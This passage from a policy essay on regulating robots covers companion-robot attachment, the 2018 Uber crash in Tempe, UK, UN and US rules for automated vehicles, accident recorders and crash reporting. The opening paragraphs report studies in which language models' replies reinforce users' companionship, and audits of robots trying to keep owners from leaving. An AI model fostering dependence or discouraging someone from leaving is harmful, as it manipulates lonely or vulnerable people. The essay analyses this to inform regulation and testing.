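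The robot's behaviour can be tested too. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite's *INTIMA* (2025) gives language models 368 prompts and checks whether their replies reinforce companionship or keep a boundary. Reinforcing replies were more common in all the models tested. The farewell study suggests a simpler audit, in which a tester says goodbye to the robot in many different ways and counts the replies in which it tries to keep her from leaving. If 300 varied farewells produced no such reply, the rule of three would put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

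That figure holds only for owners like the tester, whom the robot has just met. A robot with a memory may become possessive only after three months with somebody who has told it she has no friends. Testers could load it with an invented history of that kind, run the farewells, then repeat them with a sociable owner's history and compare the results. If the robot tries harder to keep the lonely owner from leaving, the inspector has evidence of the behaviour the rules are meant to stop, without having to diagnose anybody.

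Such tests need money and staff. 郭, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), quotes Fan Kefeng of China's electronics standards institute as saying that regulators must still work out more detailed supervision and supporting standards for the July measures. Meanwhile, the measures' fines put little pressure on companies because they are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), less than a quarter of the price of one premium UBTech companion. An order to suspend the service would hurt a company far more. Breaches of the AI Act's bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the harm condition makes those breaches harder to prove.

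### What lonely and disabled people could lose

Some people would be worse off if regulators treated all attachment as a defect. Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, studied 40 residents of a retirement facility in New Zealand over 12 weeks. Those who spent time with Paro, a robotic baby seal, became less lonely than those who did not. China's industry ministry accepts that older people benefit from robots' company. It wants basic safety and companionship functions to remain available without financial barriers, according to Geekweek's *Chiny zakazują miłości do robotów* (2026). Keeping those functions available would also stop a maker from threatening a lonely owner with the loss of her robot's company if she stops paying.

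*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger trial of Paro, in 415 people with dementia. Some received the robot, some the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and some only their usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation more than usual care did, but it did better than the disabled seal only at keeping people engaged. If a soft toy provides much of the comfort, makers have less reason to claim that a companion must optimise for attachment to help. But neither seal could talk, and conversation may do more for a lonely person without dementia.

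Disabled people also object that a rule against "dependence" could restrict someone who relies on a robot to get out of bed. She depends on it as others depend on a wheelchair, and it gives her more freedom, so the rule should not apply to her. The rule on intimate contact needs similar care. A robot that washes its owner should ask first, and she should be able to withdraw her consent at any moment, but having to confirm every movement would be intolerable. An owner with advanced dementia may not be able to give meaningful confirmation at all, and the ministry's published summary does not mention whether a relative or carer could give it for her.

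Attachment to a robot can also hurt people when the robot hasn't manipulated or deceived them. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who saw the robot as a friend. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners keep their robots running. China's July measures require providers to notify users before ending a service, which gives families time to prepare but does not keep the robot working.

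## Automated vehicles: authorisation and supervision in service

The owner of a companion robot chose to live with it, but driverless cars spend all day in public predicting the movements of strangers who never agreed to this. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached about 8,000 cars in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Governments have had longer to write rules for these cars than for any other robot that works among the public.

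### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. An Uber employee was behind the wheel as safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

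| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
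| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road in good time, but the software failed to predict her path. Uber's software first classified an object, then predicted its path from a typical goal for that class and the positions where the sensors had already tracked it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. This left it with a single position, which gives no direction of travel, so it repeatedly treated her as if she had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily.

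The typical goals that the software assigned to objects did not help either. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane, and gave an unknown object no goal. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from her measured speed and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

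A correct prediction would have left the car enough room to stop. Even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 42 m to stop. It was 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and still about 50 m away at 2.6 seconds.

When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had designed this pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the safety driver take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. The car travelled about 19 m during the pause. By then the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and for such cases the design called for an alarm and gentle slowing, without hard braking to reduce the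 force of the impact. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have stopped within about 21 m of detecting the danger, and it had about 22 m available. Because brakes take a moment to build up force, the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it overstates the system's performance, but it supports the case for a simple safety controller that works independently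 of the complicated driving software.

### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds before the crash until one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

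The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing under the influence of drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. That ranking is easy to dispute. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times. Research on vigilance predicts that somebody in her position will stop paying attention, and the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The company had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the recordings.

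The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads and judge whether the safeguards were good enough. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it before issuing a permit. It also asked the association of state vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

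Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when it reclassifies the object. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the revised version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of improvement because Uber already knew how the crash had happened when it made the change, although keeping the track should also help with other misclassified people.

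### Who answers for the driving in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. It would therefore not have covered the Tempe car, which had a safety driver. Trials of that kind remain under ordinary traffic law. The Act is for the next stage, when the person in the car may stop watching or nobody is in it.

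A company first asks the transport secretary to authorise the vehicle, which must be able to drive itself safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The secretary decides what counts as safe by applying a statement of safety principles. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the statement's objective is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

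Matching a careful driver is a higher standard than matching the average driver. Suppose careless drivers cover a fifth of all miles and cause three-fifths of all crashes. Careful drivers then crash at half the average rate per mile, so a driverless fleet that crashed 30% less often than average would still crash more often than they do.

The Act also settles in advance who is responsible for what:

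| Who | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Authorised Self-Driving Entity, usually the maker or software developer | How the vehicle drives while it is driving itself |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with no user in charge | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as breakdowns |
| User in charge, a person in the vehicle who could take over | Responding when the vehicle asks her to take over, and duties such as insurance |

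If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user in charge commits no offence. The government takes the matter up with the Authorised Self-Driving Entity. It can order the company to correct the fault or make amends to those affected, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It is a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information. This arrangement suits a machine whose individual movements nobody orders, because the company accepts responsibility for all of them before the first journey.

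The Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to report every year. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* consultation, the safety principles will guide decisions on deployment and may also guide later monitoring. A car could therefore be authorised and later lose its authorisation if it performs poorly on the road.

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of its framework is still in preparation. The government consulted until 9 September 2026 on ten draft safety principles, which include cyber resilience and explainability, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. A 2018 law let ministers list vehicles as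 automated, but they had listed none by June 2026, according to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). The government announced pilot services of self-driving taxis and buses for spring 2026, ahead of the full framework, as Weightmans' *Automated Vehicles* reports.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. It voted on the same requirements twice, once under each of two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, whose parties include Japan and EU countries, a manufacturer whose system is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and leaves each country to decide how to put the rules into its own law.

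UN Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. CTV News counts 62 parties, so at least 13 would have to object, which is unlikely because the vote was unanimous. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

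The rules cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and conditions in which the system is designed to work. Uber's was a mapped 11.2-mile loop at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes what a maker has to provide:

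- a safety management system, which an authority audits, covering how the company finds and controls risks
- a safety case arguing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with an analysis of the situations the vehicle could reasonably meet
- monitoring after sale, with reports of significant safety events to the authorities

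The European Union already had similar rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission adopted in 2022 and which supplement performance tests with the maker's own evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the UN drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulations. This approach suits machines that will meet situations nobody can list in advance. An auditor in Tempe could have asked to see the analysis of people crossing away from crosswalks and discovered that there was none, whereas a fixed test with a dummy on a crosswalk might have missed the problem.

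Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have makers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, without presuming any one approach to be better. One maker might model a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and another a driver who reacts in 1.5. At 50 km/h, the driver with the longer reaction time travels over 10 m farther before braking. A car that matched that driver could hit a child whom the quicker-reacting driver would have avoided. Authorities will need to compare these assumptions across makers to stop the most convenient one from spreading.

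Officials are already working on amendments, and the papers for their October 2026 meetings, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, show which problems they expect. Japan's paper covers "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network does everything from perception to decision. It lists difficulties with reproducing their behaviour and establishing the cause of an accident, and suggests considering specific requirements. After the Tempe crash, investigators could identify the rule that discarded Herzberg's track because the software classified and predicted in separate steps. A single network may have no such steps. The Netherlands would regulate AI through an audited management system covering data, training and changes to the model, so that updated models would not each need a new approval. That would be practical for weekly updates, but an audit of the process could miss an update that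 made the driving worse.

Monitoring has a similar weakness if it counts only crashes, because the regulator learns nothing until somebody gets hurt. A European Commission paper tested whether simple measurements could give earlier warning, using data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This measurement would still raise many false alarms, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes, and it gives no warning of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

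### American self-certification

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards and can then sell it without prior approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, and none tests whether a car correctly predicts what pedestrians will do. Some also assume that a car has a driver. *Technical Translation Research* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a review of 81 standards to find out how they apply to unconventional vehicles, particularly those that drive themselves.

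For an automated car, a recall usually means a software update. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while it was being towed backwards and at an angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The company updated the software and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. A software recall can correct a whole fleet in days, which is impossible with a faulty airbag, but it starts only after the mistake has happened on a public road.

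States decide who may drive, and some require permits for driverless cars. California used this power against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. No federal recall could have taken the cars off the road so quickly, but a state's permit rules apply only within that state.

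Federal proposals have moved slowly. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme, AV STEP, in which companies would submit their vehicles and safety processes for review. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill of early 2026, would require a safety case but greatly raise the number of vehicles a maker could exempt from existing standards. The United States also voted for the UN rules under the 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start the process of adopting a regulation, but can give notice that it is unable to.

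NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and may add chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment. Public comments are due to close on 31 July 2027. The guidance will be voluntary, although the NTSB asked for compulsory self-assessments in 2019. Britain's delayed scheme at least leads to a licence that the government can withdraw, while the American process might create no new duties.

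### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign, because children may run across the road. In autumn 2025 a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 similar cases, several after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported more violations in the new year, and the NTSB began its own investigation.

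None of the cars in the Austin reports had hit a child. These cases might have gone unnoticed in a system that relies on crashes to reveal faults, but the buses carried cameras and the traffic code had a clear rule. Regulators could say that the cars were wrong without showing what they had predicted. The repeated violations also show the limits of a recall, since a maker can certify that it has installed the new software on every car and still not have fixed the behaviour.

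A second case is harder to judge. In January 2026 a child ran into the road from behind a parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

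Waymo's comparison starts when the child appears, so it takes the car's approach speed as given. But a careful driver outside a school expects children to run out and may already have slowed to 10 mph. NHTSA's question about caution is therefore the better one for a machine that acts on predictions, although it requires the agency to decide how cautious a car should be about children it cannot yet see.

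### People who help from a distance

A British paper for the October meetings, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides the remote work that people do for driverless cars into four categories. In remote termination, a person disables the automated driving. In remote fleet management, a person observes without driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information while it continues to drive, for example that a lane is closed. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from elsewhere.

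The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters for safety. A remote driver needs a fast, reliable connection and faces teleoperation's usual problems of attention and delay. A remote assistant can take longer to respond if the car waits somewhere safe, but a wrong answer can send a safely stopped car into danger. If the law imposed a driver's duties only on people who steer, companies could avoid those duties by describing almost all their remote staff as assistants.

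There can also be too few remote assistants to meet demand. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo said that the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and that the surge of requests caused delays. If 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, three or four assistants are busy on average. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, the average rises to 40. The British paper suggests possible requirements for how a system must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. A regulator could ask for a test with a whole fleet, because a single car with an available assistant would pass easily.

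### What the crash figures show

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took the cars' crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and built a human benchmark from crash and mileage data for the same areas and types of road and vehicle.

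Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). There were also significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

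All the researchers worked for Waymo, but the crash reports are public and outsiders can repeat much of the calculation. The human rate depends partly on an estimate of how many minor injuries are never reported to the police. Deaths are too rare to support a conclusion, because human drivers would cause fewer than one over this distance at the national rate in the RAND calculation. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not directly show whether the vehicles are as safe as careful and competent drivers, which is the British test.

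Even so, a reduction of this size is hard to explain by the method alone. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than ordinary drivers would have on those roads. This evidence does not apply to other companies' cars, and it cannot rule out a specific fault, such as driving past a stopped school bus, which does not affect the crash rate unless it causes a crash.

### From the road to the pavement and the kitchen

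The British idea of a named company that answers for the machine's behaviour would transfer most easily to other robots. A home robot could have an authorised entity that accepts responsibility for its movements while it acts by itself, and a licensed operator if staff supervise it remotely. Neither role is specific to road vehicles. The audited safety management system and the safety case would also transfer, and both already have counterparts in product safety law.

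Monitoring household robots in service would be especially valuable because makers have so little experience of them in homes. If 100,000 robots each worked two hours a day, a fault that injures somebody once in ten million hours would appear about every 50 days, though tests before sale would probably miss it. But monitoring them would intrude more on privacy than monitoring robotaxis does, because they record families at home rather than public streets. Makers could report falls, emergency stops and unexpected contacts without sending images, though investigators would sometimes need the images to understand what happened.

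The operational design domain works less well indoors. Waymo can map a city and keep its cars inside the mapped area, while a home changes when somebody moves a chair or a grandchild visits. The maker of a home robot could still exclude stairs, or program it to stop carrying hot liquids when it detects a child. The idea is easier to apply to delivery robots on pavements, since a city can approve particular streets and hours.

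These robots most lack a standard of good behaviour. A regulator can compare an automated car with a careful driver because there is a driving test, a traffic code and a century of accident records. There are hardly any such rules for pedestrians. Stopping abruptly on a pavement is not an offence, so if a robot does so and trips a blind person, an inspector has no broken rule to cite. Some American states treat delivery robots as pedestrians and limit their weight and speed. These rules limit how hard a robot can hit someone but barely address who should give way.

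A regulator also can't always suspend a fleet. Passengers can usually find another taxi, but someone who relies on a robot to get out of bed can't wait for the software to improve, so the authority would need a way to restrict dangerous functions and keep the essential ones. Hospitals and care homes may be the best places to start. Their staff already train to lift and move patients safely, which gives an assessor a human standard for at least one task, and somebody is on duty to help if the robot has to stop.

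## Records, accident reports and liability

Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying laundry down the hallway of a private house, and a visitor reading her phone is standing in its way. The robot's forecaster gives an 85% probability that she will step aside. The robot keeps walking, she doesn't move, and it knocks her down and breaks her wrist. Whether anyone finds out why, and whether she is compensated, depends largely on what the robot recorded and who has to hand over the record.

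### What a useful record holds

The visitor can testify that the robot hit her. To explain why it kept walking, an investigator needs an entry for each stage of the robot's loop:

| Entry | In the hallway | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Person 2 m ahead, standing still | Did the robot detect her? |
| Prediction | 85% steps aside, 15% stays | Was the forecast reasonable? |
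| Alternatives | Wait 4 s, or turn back | Did the robot have a safer choice? |
| Action | Walked on at 0.8 m/s | Did the robot move as planned? |
| Software version | Forecaster updated two days earlier | Did an update introduce the fault? |

The record should also show whether the software or a remote operator was in control.

If a robot forecasts an 85% chance that a person will step aside, it should be wrong about 15 times in 100, so one wrong forecast does not prove that the forecaster was faulty. An investigator would have to check many other occasions on which it gave about 85%, and one robot's record of one afternoon would not contain enough of them. If people stepped aside in 850 cases out of 1,000, the forecaster was accurate, and the fault lies in a planner that keeps the robot walking when there is a 15% chance of hitting somebody. If they stepped aside in only 600, the forecaster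 was badly wrong. The distinction matters for liability when one company supplies the forecaster and another the planner.

A robot that runs on a single end-to-end network may have no separate forecast to record. The maker can store the camera images and the exact version of the network, then rerun the network on those images, but an investigator still has to work out why it responds as it does.

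### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applied the proposal to robots that reason about ethical rules, and noted that researchers had yet to work out what to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gave a fuller list of what to record, including compressed camera images, sound, motor commands, joint positions and the robot's high-level decisions.

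*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each entry carries the date, the time and a checksum, a short code computed from the entry's contents to reveal accidental damage. The checksum is not cryptographic, so somebody who altered an entry could compute a matching new one. A court would want stronger protection, such as a digital signature.

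The draft has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but this field is optional, like nearly all the others, so a robot could comply while recording little more than the time. The draft has no field for predictions or rejected alternatives, although makers can define their own fields.

When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A recorder with room for 100,000 entries that writes ten a second fills up in under three hours. If the hallway robot went back to its laundry after the accident, it could overwrite the evidence by the evening. A home robot's recorder would need to lock the relevant entries whenever the robot has an unexpected collision.

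Winfield's group has also tested whether such a log helps investigators. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), the group staged a warehouse accident with volunteers. One of them, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton that helps the arms lift. He scuffled with a co-worker, who fell, and later a box fell on Paul while he worked alone. Two volunteer investigators, who had been told only the type of robot involved, interviewed everyone and then read the log, which recorded data once a second.

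In the second accident, every reading in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the exoskeleton had lost power. A manager had suggested that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement. The log did not settle whether Paul had pushed his co-worker in the scuffle. It showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he had not, but a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor readings. A push can also be over in less than a second, between two log entries.

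This evidence is modest because it comes from one staged accident, and no second team tried to solve it without the log. The organisers had also planned the power cut, which is much easier to identify from a log than a bad forecast. But the trial shows why a recorder needs an alarm for its own failures. The investigators recommended such an alarm for the muscle sensors and a way to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load.

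### Transparency levels and car recorders

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, lets a regulator or buyer specify how much an autonomous system must reveal and to whom. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, each running from 0 (no transparency) to 5. On the users' scale, the lower levels call for documentation and training material. At level 3 the user can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. On the investigators' scale, the higher levels cover recorders and what they store about the system's decisions.

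The scales are separate because a robot can be transparent to one group and opaque to another. The owner in the example might get a spoken explanation of every movement while the visitor, who is a member of the public, gets none. IEEE 7001 does not set the level a home robot must reach, so a maker can follow it and still reveal very little.

The event data recorders in American cars have traditionally stored about five seconds of speed, braking and similar data before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule extending this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second. These recorders suit cars with human drivers, whose reasons nobody can record. In the Tempe crash, one would have shown the car's speed, but investigators needed Uber's own logs to learn that its software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

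United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require another recorder, which logs when the system was driving and when it asked the driver to take over. A home robot with remote operators needs the same kind of record.

### How long the record lasts

European law will require some records, for different periods:

| Rule | What somebody must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
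| Machinery Regulation | Log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| AI Act | Automatic logs of a high-risk system, if the company controls them | Six months |

The first rule is the most relevant to the hallway, but its scope is limited. It applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, so it is again uncertain whether a frozen network counts. It also covers only the decisions of a safety system. If the maker classified the forecaster as a route planner with no safety function, the regulation may not require the robot to keep the 85%. The maker keeps the data only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks, so the rule gives the visitor no right to see it.

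The AI Act's duty to keep logs will apply to machinery only through the Commission's new requirements, which are due by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reprints the clause that sets this deadline. The Act's six-month period for keeping logs is a minimum, so it does not have to weaken the one-year rule.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's concern about the period before then. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, and no record shows the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. From January 2027, the one-year rule addresses part of this complaint, because a learned braking system clearly has a safety function. But the unions are right about access, since the driver and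 the safety representative are no more entitled to the data than the visitor is.

All these periods can also run out before a lawsuit starts. European product liability law normally gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the visitor waits 18 months to see whether her wrist heals, the maker may have lawfully deleted the forecast by then. She or her lawyer should write to the maker within days of the accident to ask it to preserve the record.

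### The privacy cost

A robot's numerical data takes up little space. If each entry is one kilobyte and the robot writes ten a second for eight hours a day, a year's record is about 105 gigabytes. Four cameras that each save ten 50-kilobyte images a second would produce about 21 terabytes in the same time. A stranger could use those images to reconstruct a year of family life.

Makers therefore have two good reasons to keep the numbers and discard the images. But the numbers come from the same detector that may have failed. If the log lists no person in the hallway, only an image can show that the visitor was there. The robot could hold the last minute of images in memory, overwrite them continually and save them only after an unexpected collision, much as a car's recorder saves its data when an airbag goes off. This would protect most of the family's privacy, but it would lose the images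 of near misses, from which the maker might have learned about the fault.

Somebody also has to control access to a robot's records. In the United States, a 2015 law makes the data in a car's event recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it, unless another listed exception applies. The law does not cover household robots. In Europe, a visitor recorded by a household robot can use data protection law to ask the maker for a copy of her personal data, which would include recognisable images of her and arguably the robot's forecast about her. The maker normally has a month to answer, but may withhold material to protect other people or trade secrets.

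A fuller record exposes the maker to privacy claims as well as injury claims. In a hypothetical case from the litigator's commentary on Mondaq, a robot cuts a child's face. While looking for evidence about the injury, the family's lawyers discover that the robot had also filmed the child's bedroom and sent maps of the house to the maker for training. American makers may decide it is safer to record less. A rule that fixed the contents of an accident record, and barred the maker from using it for training or marketing, would weaken that incentive.

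### Who has to report the accident

If the robot had been a driverless car on an American road, its maker would have had five days to report the accident. The duty comes from an order NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to the companies the agency has served with it.

A company must report a crash involving an automated car within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The automated system counts as engaged if it was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot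 avoid reporting by handing control to a person just before impact. Failure to report can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports omitted that the San Francisco pedestrian had been dragged.

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Outsiders would need all three to understand why the car moved as it did. NHTSA also acknowledges on its crash data page that some of the published data has been wrong because companies confused fully automated systems with driver assistance.

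In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) records 14 comments on the extension, most of them supportive. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work. It estimates that all the companies together now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, about the working time of ten full-time employees. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so reporting each one would take more work than that figure suggests, though a monthly count might not. The order, issued in April 2025, expires after three years, and NHTSA plans a permanent rule.

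None of this applies in the hallway. The order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it excludes home humanoids and probably most delivery robots built for pavements. Other laws cover part of the gap:

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover the hallway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA order | Listed kinds of crash | Five days, or monthly | No |
| US consumer product law | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours | Yes, if the maker sees signs of a defect |
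| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Death or serious harm to health caused by a consumer product | Without undue delay | Probably |
| AI Act, serious incidents | Death or serious harm linked to high-risk AI | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Not directly if the robot is machinery |

Under American consumer law, the duty to report an accident depends on the maker's judgement. After one fall, the maker can say that an 85% forecast was bound to be wrong sometimes and that it sees no defect. The NHTSA order leaves less room for this argument because it requires reports of collisions with pedestrians, whatever the cause. The AI Act requires the provider to report once it establishes a causal link between the AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

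No accident-reporting duty for humanoids is triggered by a simple fact, such as the robot knocking somebody down or falling within reach of a person. Reports should also state the software version, what the robot predicted and who was in control. Makers would have to disclose how many hours their robots worked, since 20 injuries in ten thousand hours is a far higher rate than 20 in ten million. The duty should also cover people who fall while jumping out of a robot's way. NHTSA counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact involving a vehicle, so its figures leave out a pedestrian who twists her ankle while dodging an automated car.

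### Remote identification

A person hit by a robot on a pavement might not know whose it was. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for drones. Since September 2023, American operators have had to comply with Remote ID, under which most registered drones broadcast an identification code with their position, altitude and speed. The broadcast also gives the position of the control station or, for older drones with an add-on module, the take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a suitable phone, but only the Federal Aviation Administration and authorised officials can link the code to a registered owner.

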